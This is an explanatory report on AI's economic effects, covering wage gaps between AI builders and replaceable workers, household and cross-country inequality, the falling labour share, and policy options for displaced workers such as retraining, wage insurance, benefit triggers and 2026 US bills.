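Workplace experiments mostly suggest that AI helps the least skilled workers most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced a tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Newcomers and weaker agents improved by roughly 30%, while the best agents hardly improved, probably because the tool had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed on their methods.

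AI can also widen the gap between strong and weak performers. When Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, the stronger businesses did about 15% better and the weaker ones about 8% worse. Unlike a support agent, who can copy a suggested reply, a business owner has to judge which advice is worth following.

These studies also compare people who do the same job and keep it. A newcomer who becomes 30% more productive benefits only if companies still hire newcomers, and employment has been weakening for young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI.

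*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) groups workers by their relation to AI instead of by skill. AI can replace some, such as customer-service staff and routine programmers. Others, such as machine-learning engineers, build AI and also work with it elsewhere in the economy. A third group, including nurses and managers, falls into neither category.

While companies use both AI and replaceable workers for the same tasks, these workers' pay equals the price of AI. That price depends on the pay of the people who make AI and on how much they can produce. Combining the two conditions gives:

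builders' wage ÷ replaceable workers' wage = (c × A)^(1/α)

A is the productivity of AI production, α (alpha) is the builders' share of the cost of making AI, and c is a constant that depends only on α. If builders account for half the cost, the exponent is two, and a 10% rise in AI productivity increases the wage ratio by 21%.

In the equation, the pay gap between the two groups doesn't depend on how many workers are in each. Suppose a government retrains thousands of call-centre staff as AI engineers. The extra engineers bring down engineers' pay. This makes AI cheaper, which lowers the pay of the remaining call-centre staff in the same proportion. The people who retrained earn more, but the proportional gap between the two jobs doesn't change. This holds only while companies are still replacing workers with AI, and that phase would end if enough workers moved from one job to the other.

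In one of Jackson and Kanik's examples, the three groups are equally large and equally important to production, and replaceable workers do half the work of making AI. By the time AI has taken over all their other tasks, the model's equations give these changes:

| | Change since before AI |
|---|---|
| Total output | +10% |
| Pay of AI builders | +65% |
| Pay of workers in neither group | +10% |
| Pay of replaceable workers | −45% |

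From then on, everyone's pay grows with output again, but builders earn three times as much as replaceable workers. If AI also takes over those workers' role in making AI, the gap keeps widening.

The model is useful for showing that AI can halve some people's pay while the economy grows. It is less useful for estimating how much the builders would gain, because in its basic version people make AI without chips or data centres. Jackson and Kanik accept that the owners of any scarce input would share in those gains.

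In *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), Emma Rockall, Marina Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) find that AI could reduce wage inequality by displacing well-paid workers, but increase wealth inequality because high earners often own a lot of capital and would profit from higher returns on it.

### What happens to household incomes

Suppose 100 households have a combined income of $10 million a year. With a labour share of 60%, they receive $6 million in pay and $4 million from capital. Their combined income then grows by a third, to $13.3 million, and the labour share falls to 45%, roughly as in the extreme scenario. Total pay is still $6 million, so all of the extra $3.3 million goes to owners of capital.

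The table divides capital income in proportion to actual US wealth in the third quarter of 2025, using Federal Reserve figures collected by the website Wealth in America. The pay figures are invented and stay the same throughout.

| Households, by wealth | Share of US wealth | Pay per household | Total income before | Total income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 | 31.7% | $400,000 | $1,668,000 | $2,725,000 | +63% |
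| Next 9 | 36.4% | $150,000 | $312,000 | $447,000 | +43% |
| Next 40 | 29.4% | $65,000 | $94,000 | $119,000 | +26% |
| Poorest 50 | 2.5% | $33,000 | $35,000 | $37,000 | +5% |

The richest household gains more than $1 million, and each of the poorest 50 gains about $1,700. Nobody becomes poorer, but only because the example leaves every household's pay unchanged. If AI cut pay in some jobs and raised it in others, many households in the lower half would lose far more than $1,700.

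Wealth has since become slightly more concentrated. By November 2026 the top 1% held 32.5%, the highest share since records began in 1989, and the bottom half held 2.3%, according to Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*. Changes this small are uncertain because the detailed survey behind the figures takes place only every three years and the Fed forecasts the quarters after the latest survey, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*.

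The example may understate the inequality, since ordinary families hold much of their wealth in their homes, and AI doesn't make a house more productive. The bottom half owns only 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds (FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*), while the richest 1% own more than half of stock wealth (International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026)). If the gains followed share ownership, each of the poorest 50 households would get about $730, and the richest household would get more than $1.6 million. The FRED category leaves out workplace pensions, which would spread the gains a little more widely.

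### All owners, or a few AI companies?

Suppose a law firm pays staff $100,000 a year to review contracts, and an AI company could do the same work at a cost of $10,000. If several AI companies offer equally good systems, competition pushes the price towards $10,000 and the law firm saves almost $90,000. If law firms also compete with each other, much of that saving reaches their clients as lower fees. But an AI company with no rivals could charge nearly $100,000 and keep almost all of the gain.

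Jackson and Kanik find that a monopolist would sell less AI than competing firms would, and at a higher price. Replaceable workers' pay would fall less and builders' pay would rise less, so the wage gap would be narrower. Output would also be lower, and part of it would go to the monopolist's shareholders. Slower replacement of workers is a poor argument for an AI monopoly, because a competitive economy would produce enough extra output to compensate replaceable workers and leave all workers better off.

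Competition between AI developers doesn't guarantee that customers benefit, either. If chips or electricity are scarce, their suppliers can raise prices until they collect most of the gain. Small savers may also be unable to invest in the companies that profit most. In Forethought's *will automation cause runaway inequality*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that returns are moving into private markets, which are open mainly to the rich, and that this is already concentrating wealth. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the wealth of the top 0.1% of Americans has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% grew by 68%. This fits Trammell's argument, but a long rise in share prices could produce the same gap, since the very rich own so many shares.

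Profits so far don't look like those of an AI monopoly. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) reports that between 2019 and mid-2026, profits rose by about 300% in computers and electronics and 270% in the information industry, before adjusting for inflation. They also rose by 292% in chemicals, which includes medicines, and by 590% in fossil fuels, while GDP grew by 53.5%. AI may account for some of the first two increases, but it can't be the main reason for the others.

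### Why American workers' share is already low

US employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates, in the third quarter of 2026. Their share for the full year is on track to fall below half for the first time since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers businesses outside farming and counts part of the income of the self-employed as pay, was 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since 1947.

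Neither number means that capital receives the other half. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, break down each dollar of income for the second quarter, when employees' share was slightly higher:

| Where a dollar of US income went | Cents |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits | 50.4 |
| Profits after tax, interest and rent | about 17 |
| Owners of unincorporated businesses | 6.7 |
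| Replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software | about 17 |
| Taxes on production, imports and company profits | 9.8 |

After taxes and worn-out equipment are subtracted, employees received 68.3% of what remained, about the same as in the late 1940s. DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes, conclude that talk of a record low is misleading. They are right that the gross figure overstates what owners receive. But on the measure they prefer, employees' share has fallen from about 75% in the 1970s, and the share that clearly goes to capital has risen from 17% to 22.6% since 2000.

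The choice of measure will matter more as AI spreads. Companies have to replace AI servers every few years, so the more servers they buy, the more income they spend replacing them. That would lower workers' share of gross income even if shareholders were no better off.

AI is unlikely to explain much of the decline so far in workers' share of income. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) finds that the share has fallen 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level, in a pattern similar to recoveries before 2000. The fall came almost entirely from changes within industries, not from growth in industries that employ few people. For the longer decline since the early 2000s, the paper mentions research on technology, very large "superstar" firms and companies' growing power to charge more than their costs. A GDN Online news report adds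 weaker unions and globalisation.

In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, blames the decline on a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring. He doesn't think 50% is the lowest workers' share can go. His explanation fits the timing of the decline better than AI does, since AI still saves only about 2% of work hours. But if their share was already shrinking before AI became important, there is less reason to assume that AI's gains will reach workers automatically.

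### Would wealth concentrate without limit?

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, unless strong redistribution or a shock such as a major war interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was probably wrong about the past but right about a future in which machines can do all work. As long as machines need workers, accumulating capital lowers the returns on it and raises wages, which limits inequality, but full automation would remove that limit.

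Suppose two families live entirely on capital that earns 5% a year. One saves 80% of its income and the other 20%, so their fortunes grow by 4% and 1% a year. The ratio between their fortunes grows tenfold in about 80 years, or in about 27 years if automation raises the return to 15%. Today the poorer family could also save from wages, which is how many people without an inheritance build wealth. Once work pays almost nothing, a family that starts with no capital has nothing to save.

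Large families slow the process down. At 4% a year, a fortune roughly triples in 30 years, so if three children inherit it equally, each is about as rich as the parent was. At 12%, it grows thirtyfold, and dividing it among heirs makes little difference.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the essay combines several separate questions, such as how easily machines replace people and how fast equipment wears out. The rate of wear matters a great deal in the example above. A machine that earns 20% of its price a year but loses 15% to wear leaves its owner only 5%, so owners could receive nearly all gross income without their fortunes growing quickly. Whether the labour share goes to zero depends on how easily machines replace people. If people keep even a few essential tasks, their pay could be a large part of a very rich economy's income.

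In *Dos Capital*, a reply to the essay and the discussion around it, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economists often leave the key assumptions in such debates unstated. One such assumption here is that today's owners and their heirs will keep their property for generations, through changes that could transform governments and armies as well as factories.

A smaller labour share also doesn't necessarily mean more concentrated capital. If every household owned the same amount of capital, the labour share could fall to zero without making any household richer than another. Trammell and Patel's warning about what would follow full automation is convincing, but compounding on this scale takes generations. Before 2045, inequality will probably depend more on who already owns capital than on how fast fortunes grow.

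### When output rose before wages

Britain's early industrialisation is the best-known case of a technology that enriched the country long before it enriched most workers. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compares output per worker with wages adjusted for the cost of living:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

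On these figures, a labour share of 60% in 1780 would have fallen to about 46% by 1840, almost exactly the change in the household example. The calculation is rough because output and wages are adjusted using different price indexes. Workers eventually caught up, but not within the working life of someone who started in 1780. Handloom weavers did much worse than the average worker. Their trade had boomed when machines first made yarn cheap, but they lost more than half their earnings in the decades after 1805, even before power looms had replaced most of them.

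Historians have argued about the wage figures for generations. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that manual workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein's 1998 estimates, which Allen uses, show much slower growth. Gregory Clark then calculated faster growth using a new price index, but in 2007 Allen replaced several of Clark's price series and got a result close to Feinstein's. Much of the dispute is about what workers paid for food, rent and clothing. Wages very likely lagged behind output for decades, but the length of the lag depends on which price series is right.

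Machines may not have been the only cause either. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, taxed imported grain heavily until 1846, and had a fast-growing population. Allen argues that the new technology made capital scarce and profitable, and that wages rose once owners had reinvested enough of their profits. AI could also make capital scarce and profitable, but the later rise in wages depended on new factories still needing workers.

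This makes Jones's forecast that AI's effects will take decades less reassuring. A slow transition gives governments time to act, but if they don't, two generations may bear the losses and their grandchildren get the benefits.

### Countries that sell labour and countries that own machines

In a 2024 study of AI and work, IMF economists estimated that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in rich countries, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income ones. These figures include both jobs that AI would improve and jobs it would replace, so poor countries face less disruption at first but also have less to gain. *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap*, a 2025 IMF working paper, also accounts for differences in countries' preparedness and access to technology. It finds that AI could raise growth in rich countries more than twice as much as in low-income countries, and that better preparation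 would narrow this gap but not close it.

Countries may gain unequally from AI partly because few of them own much of the computing power it uses. Researchers at Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025. Businesses elsewhere can rent AI over the internet, but the profits go abroad and a foreign company or government can cut off access. Countries that make the equipment are in a stronger position. US net imports of large computers, mostly for AI, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023, according to Roytburg. Taiwan, which makes many of the chips and servers, is among the main beneficiaries.

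Countries that export office work have more to lose. Call centres and similar services employ about 1.8 million people in the Philippines and bring in roughly 8% of its GDP. Suppose an American company pays $10 million a year to a call centre in Manila and then switches to an AI service that costs $2 million. The company saves $8 million, an AI provider in California earns $2 million, and the Philippines loses $10 million of exports. For the United States this is a productivity gain. If all of this happened within one country, its government could tax the companies that gained to help the call-centre staff, but the Philippine government can't tax the two American companies.

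Poor countries could also find it harder to get much richer through low-wage manufacturing, as South Korea and then China did. Investors build factories in poor countries partly because wages there are low. If robots did the work, investors might instead prefer countries with reliable electricity and customers nearby. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), IMF economists describe how better robots could draw investment from poor countries to rich ones. Trammell suggests in Forethought's interview that catch-up growth, in which poor countries grow faster than rich ones, could end.

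*The Next Great Divergence* (2025), a United Nations Development Programme report on Asia and the Pacific, warns that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries after decades in which it narrowed. The region includes some of the world's leading AI developers as well as places where many people have no reliable internet connection. Cheap medical advice or tutoring could be worth more in a village without a doctor than in a city with many. These services would improve people's lives, but they would not replace the export income that paid for roads, power stations and imported medicine.

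### Losing the power to stop work

Workers can bargain because employers need them. A strike at a bakery costs the owner sales, but the owner loses little if machines can bake the bread. The threat of automation can weaken workers' bargaining power before the machines arrive, because an employer who could replace workers next year has less reason to offer them a raise now.

A government that relies on taxes from wages, and needs citizens to work in its offices and army, has practical reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Those reasons would weaken if most revenue came from a few AI companies and machines did much of the state's work. Some governments with large oil revenues already depend little on taxing their citizens, and many of them are autocracies, although Norway shows that a country with strong institutions can avoid becoming one.

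Britain's workers had little political power during their long wait for higher wages. Most could not vote, unions were illegal from 1799 to 1824, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812. Voters in today's democracies have much more power, and economic disruption can lead them to demand more. Jackson and Kanik point to the American populists of the 1890s, whose calls for redistribution followed a major technological disruption and had lasting effects on politics. But voters have the most influence while governments still depend on them, so workers could more easily secure a share of AI's gains before they lose their bargaining power than afterwards.

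## What can governments do for workers displaced by AI?

Experienced workers who lose their jobs usually lose more income from lower pay in the next job than from the months without work. The economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the 1980s. More than five years later, these workers still earned about 25% less than they could have expected had they kept their jobs. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, an article from the Chicago Fed, points out that ordinary unemployment insurance does not compensate workers for lower pay in a new job.

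Displaced workers lose more when jobs are scarce. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated that men with at least three years in a job lose the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings over the 20 years after a mass layoff if unemployment is below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it is above 8%. For someone who earned $60,000 a year, that is $84,000 or $168,000. If AI displaced many people at once, it would itself weaken the labour market and so increase each worker's loss.

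Changing occupation adds to the loss of earnings. A claims clerk can still use what she knows about claims at another insurer, but a shop won't pay her for it. Christopher Huckfeldt found that the cost of job loss falls mostly on people who end up in less skilled occupations. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in a worker's old occupation require new skills, so workers who lack them move to occupations that pay less.

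### Retraining

The most encouraging evidence for retraining comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lost their jobs because of imports. Whether a group of workers qualified depended partly on luck, because some government investigators were more lenient than others. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) used this to study the programme's effect on about 300,000 workers. The aid was worth about $25,000 a year for two years, including $10,000 a year for training, and the rest was extended unemployment benefit. Trainees gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they studied, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more than similar workers who didn't retrain.

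The annual gain had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman thinks the courses, which were mostly short and vocational, taught skills that went out of date. He estimates that the programme returned between zero and 9% a year on its full cost, and considers this a lower bound.

Ordinary federal training has a worse record. In a national evaluation that began in 2011, researchers randomly assigned jobseekers at 28 local agencies to different levels of help. Personal help from staff raised earnings, but adding access to training money made no measurable difference over 30 months. Many people in the comparison group found training elsewhere, so this was a weak test of training itself.

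*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined 23 million records from the programme's successor. Only about 5% of participants received any training. Among those whose jobs before and after could be compared, 45% returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. Low funding may be part of the problem, since the government spends only about $2,500 per person on training vouchers, or $500 million a year for some 200,000 people.

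Programmes tied to particular industries do much better. They screen applicants, train them for jobs that local employers are trying to fill, and help with practical problems. Lawrence Katz and co-authors reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found earnings gains of just over 10% to about 40%. Apprenticeships also had some of the best results in Jacobs and Canedy's data, but they made up only 2% of training. The people in these trials were mostly low-paid workers entering a better occupation, not professionals forced out of one. One of the most successful programmes, run by Per Scholas in New York, trained people for IT support, much of which AI can now do.

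*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. For workers from highly exposed occupations, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24, mostly because they moved into less exposed work. Marginal Revolution's post of the same name (2025) quotes an earlier version, in which trainees who aimed for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less than those who took more general training, so "learn to work with AI" may be worse advice than it sounds. The gains in that version came mainly from the years when employers were shortest of staff.

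### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 and over whose new job paid no more than $50,000. It covered half the gap between old and new pay for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year. Because the payments depend on having a job, they encourage people to accept an offer sooner.

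*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the scheme's minimum age. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8–17 percentage points in the first two years, but this effect faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more than the $68,630 earned by people just under the minimum age. They didn't end up in worse jobs, and they were no more likely to change industry. The scheme more than paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

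This tool has the strongest evidence behind it, but fewer than 0.3% of people who claimed unemployment insurance were eligible for the scheme. Canadian and German schemes showed little effect, possibly because their rules discouraged people from taking part.

The American limits would also exclude many of the people AI threatens. A programmer whose pay fell from $150,000 to $70,000 would get nothing. Without the limits she would get $40,000 a year, but taxpayers would then top up a salary that is already above average. Two years of payments also suit workers whose pay drops once better than those in occupations where pay keeps falling as AI improves.

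### Benefits, job-search help and shorter hours

Longer unemployment benefits give people time to find a suitable job, but may also make them search less hard. The second effect seems to be small. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender estimated from German records that an extra month of benefits lengthened the average time without work by only three or four days, and that the effect was no larger in recessions.

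Denmark lets firms dismiss workers easily but pays unemployment benefits for up to two years, at up to 90% of previous pay for low earners. Claimants must accept help with their job search. In 2005–06 the government randomly assigned some newly unemployed people in two regions to more intensive help, with a two-week course and frequent meetings with a caseworker. Half of this group found work within 11.5 weeks, compared with 14 weeks for the others. The meetings, which are inexpensive, seem to have mattered most.

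Shorter hours spread a loss of work across all staff. If a bakery needs 20% less labour, it can put ten bakers on a four-day week instead of dismissing two. Under Germany's short-time scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, the state replaces 60% of the take-home pay that workers lose, or 67% for parents. Nearly six million people were on it in spring 2020. In Italy, Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that a similar scheme saved many jobs after the 2008 financial crisis. But as the slump continued, the scheme also kept workers in unproductive firms and made it harder for more productive ones to grow. If a machine has permanently replaced some of the bakers' work, subsidised short hours can only delay dismissals.

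### When other occupations are shrinking too

Nearly all this evidence comes from periods when most occupations were stable or growing, so displaced workers had other jobs to move to. If 120 people compete for 100 jobs, a course that helps one of them get a job may simply leave someone else without one. This happened to some extent even in Denmark, where Pieter Gautier and co-authors found that unemployed people in the two regions who were not in the programme took longer to find work once it began. They concluded that extending the programme to the whole country would do more harm than good, although the trial alone suggested the opposite.

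Wage insurance has the same problem, since it helps people get jobs but doesn't create many. It is also unclear which jobs to train people for. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, notes that past retraining raised pay mainly in technical and health occupations, and that technical jobs now seem to be among the most exposed to AI.

Retraining would still make sense if AI mainly affected office work. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, pay falls in cognitive jobs but rises in others, so becoming an electrician would pay better than it does now. But a retraining programme might have to be very large. If 5% of America's roughly 105 million cognitive workers had to change occupation, more than five million people would need help. Trade Adjustment Assistance spent $9.2 billion on 341,000 people between 2009 and 2022, about $27,000 each. At that cost per person, helping five million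 would take about $135 billion. If robots were also taking over manual jobs, even a programme of that size would run out of occupations to train people for, and governments would need to provide income that doesn't depend on finding a job.

### Steering AI towards helping workers

Governments could also try to prevent some of the displacement. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at 25.5–33.5%, but equipment and software at only about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

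Such a gap can lead firms to replace people even when people are cheaper. In the example below, a person will do a job for $30,000 a year after tax, and a machine doing the same work uses up $35,000 of equipment and power a year.

| | Worker's cost to the firm | Machine's cost to the firm | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour taxed at 25%, machines at 5% | $40,000 | $36,800 | Machine |
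| Both taxed at 15% | $35,300 | $41,200 | Worker |

Acemoglu and his co-authors calculated that moving to the best mix of taxes would raise US employment by about 4%. Output would fall only slightly, because equal taxes mainly discourage "so-so" automation, which saves firms very little. For the same reason, no realistic tax rate would save a job that AI can do for a tenth of the cost. Many firms also rent AI by subscription and deduct the fee from their profits, just as they deduct wages, so stricter tax rules for equipment would affect them only by raising subscription prices.

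Stronger measures could reduce output considerably. In the last year of Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, the economy grows by 5.4% instead of 2%. A policy that delayed AI's effects by one year would therefore leave US GDP about 3% lower in 2030, a loss of roughly $1 trillion a year until the economy caught up.

It is also hard to tell AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them. If an employer gives customer-service staff a tool that suggests replies, it can use the time saved to serve more customers or, with the same software, to hire fewer people. Under a bill from the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, described in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), large AI companies would pay tax on their AI revenue or on the value of the tokens (units of text) they sell, whichever is higher. AI that advises a nurse would therefore be taxed like AI that replaces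 a clerk. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, companies would pay only if they used the model to reduce workforce costs, so tax officials would have to establish why a company had fewer staff.

Research grants and public purchasing avoid much of this problem. A health ministry can pay for tools that let nurses do more, and it doesn't need to classify every AI product in the country to do so. If it chooses badly, it wastes only its own budget. Fairer taxes and targeted spending are worth trying, but neither is likely to prevent displacement if AI becomes much cheaper than people for most office work.

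### Support that expands automatically

Nobody knows how many people will need help, so a fixed budget will probably be too large or too small. A government can instead decide in advance to expand support when an indicator crosses a threshold. Sen. Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) describes such a rule. All states would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. People would get 13 more weeks if average unemployment over three months reached 5.5%, or if the national average rose at least 0.5 points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. The extension would grow to 26 weeks at 6.5% unemployment, 39 weeks at 7.5% and 52 weeks at 8.5%.

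The table applies the rule to two of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, starting from today's unemployment rate of 4%. The mild case is their "substantial" scenario, shown with both a slow and a sudden rise in unemployment, and the severe case is their "extreme" scenario. The costs assume a labour force of 170 million, benefits of $600 a week, and that at any time a tenth of unemployed people would be using the extra weeks in the mild case and a third in the severe case.

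| | Mild and slow | Mild and sudden | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.6% after three years | 4.6% after nine months | 11.9% after three years |
| Extra weeks of benefits | None | 13 | 13 within months, 52 in under two years |
| Cost per year while in force | $0 | about $24 billion | up to about $210 billion |

The rule works well in the severe case, where it would cost well under 1% of GDP and wouldn't have to wait for Congress. It fails in the slow, mild case because the national unemployment rate never rises fast enough to trigger it, even though unemployment among cognitive workers rises by more than half. A second trigger could compare benefit claims from occupations exposed to AI with claims from other occupations.

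Requiring each worker to prove that AI caused their job loss would be a mistake. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) recounts that Trade Adjustment Assistance began in 1962 with a test so strict that officials approved none of the 26 applications in its first six years. In the early 1980s, the approval rate fell from 81% to below 15% after the Reagan administration became stricter about approvals. The Century Foundation has proposed that the Labor Department keep a list of affected occupations. This would be faster than investigating every firm, but the list would need frequent updates.

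Unemployment benefits also miss young people who can't find a first job, because they have no past earnings to insure. AI seems to have affected this group most so far. Bennet's bill would pay many of them $250 a week, normally for 26 weeks.

Triggers need good data. Tawil points out that the main US government survey records whether firms use AI but not how much they use it. He suggests that the Labor Department work with AI developers and payroll companies to publish more detailed figures, and that researchers agree in advance on thresholds for stronger action. Asking employers directly may not work. In 2025 New York State added a box to its mass-layoff form so that employers could report job cuts due to automation, but no company ticked it in the first months.

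Governments need to test payment systems before a crisis. In 2020 many US states had computers too old to calculate a new benefit for each person, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit. About two thirds of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned in their jobs, while others waited weeks for any money. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud in the pandemic programmes had cost $100–135 billion.

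### Acting too early or too late

Preparing too early wastes money, but how much depends on the policy. Suppose that in a severe case five million people lose their jobs and each loses $168,000 in later earnings, or $840 billion in total. If better data and reliable payments reduced that loss by a tenth, they would save workers $84 billion. Maintaining them for ten years at $1 billion a year would cost $10 billion, which would be worthwhile if the chance of the severe case were above about 12%. A permanent programme with the same benefit that cost $20 billion a year would not be worthwhile even if the severe case were certain.

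The one-tenth saving is a guess, but the calculation shows why standby measures are a better bet than large permanent ones. Mistakes with standby measures are also easier to reverse, because extended benefits end when unemployment falls. By contrast, people who spend years out of work often never recover their old earnings.

### Laws and bills at the end of 2026

The United States has less help for displaced workers than it had five years ago, because Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022. Lawmakers have proposed many replacements, but none of the bills described here had become law by early December 2026. Many of the proposals centre on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), even though government training has the weakest record of the main tools.

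The most detailed bill is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released in October. It builds on the earlier bill and would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Workers displaced by technology could get up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain.

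The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would set benefits at 75% of previous pay, up to a ceiling that must be at least two thirds of the state's average wage. If that average were $1,300 a week, the lowest permitted ceiling would be $867. With that ceiling, benefits would replace most of a clerk's pay but only about a third of the pay of a programmer who earned $2,500 a week. States would have until January 2028 to comply, so many workers would have to wait more than a year for these benefits.

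Wyden has also drafted a tax on data-centre operators to help pay for worker assistance. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the package would end several tax breaks for data centres, including faster write-offs for equipment. Ending these breaks would narrow the gap between taxes on labour and taxes on machines, but only for data-centre equipment.

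Other Democrats want to pay for jobs directly. Casar's AI tax would fund work in housing, infrastructure and care, and its rate would rise with unemployment. A bill from Chris Van Hollen would create paid jobs for the long-term unemployed. There are two million of them, according to *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026). Public jobs don't depend on private vacancies, so they would help more than training if AI reduces demand for labour everywhere. Sen. Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would use money from the AI industry for training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner have proposed that large companies report layoffs caused by AI.

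These bills have better prospects since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, according to *The First 10 Things Congress Should Do for Working Families* (Harris, 2026). Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January, and President Trump could still veto them.

European countries start with stronger benefits and short-time work schemes. The European Union also has a fund that helps pay for retraining and job-search support, generally after a restructuring in which at least 200 people lose their jobs. Since 2021 it has covered job losses caused by automation as well as trade. Because it responds to layoffs, it is poorly suited to a fall in hiring, which is what the American data show. Britain set a target in January 2026 of training ten million workers in AI skills by 2030, and created a government unit to study AI's effects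 on work. Its insurance-based unemployment benefit pays less than £100 a week for six months, regardless of past earnings.

Singapore combines income support with training. Since April 2025, people who lose a job that paid up to S$5,000 a month can receive up to S$6,000 over six months if they take part in job-search activities. Workers aged 40 and over can get up to S$3,000 a month for up to two years while they study full-time.

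China has used employment law to protect existing workers. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published as a model in December 2025, arbitrators decided that a company could not lawfully dismiss a map-data worker just because it had switched to AI. Such rulings give staff time to move to other work within the firm, but they don't help graduates looking for a first job and may make employers more reluctant to hire them.

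## How could income be shared if wages stop being most people's main income?

Wage insurance and retraining help people move from one job to another, but they would do little if few well-paid jobs were left. Governments would then have to provide much of people's income, though today they depend heavily on taxing wages.

### What a lower labour share does to a budget

In the year to September 2026, the US federal government collected $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Roughly two thirds of the revenue came from taxes on wages. Between October and April, income and payroll taxes withheld by employers and other payers made up $2.23 trillion of the $3.32 trillion in total receipts, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026).

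The effect of a falling labour share depends on how heavily a government taxes each kind of income:

change in revenue as a share of GDP = (tax rate on labour − tax rate on capital) × change in labour share

US GDP is about $32 trillion. If 60% goes to workers and they pay $3.6 trillion in federal tax, the average tax rate on labour income is about 19%. The remaining federal taxes on incomes and profits come to about $1.4 trillion, or 11% of capital income. A 15-point fall in the labour share would therefore reduce federal revenue by about 1.2% of GDP.

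| Trillions of dollars a year | Today | Labour share of 45%, same GDP | Labour share of 45%, GDP a third larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on labour income | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Tax on capital income | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Tariffs and other revenue | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total revenue | 5.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Revenue as a share of GDP | 16.9% | 15.7% | 15.7% |

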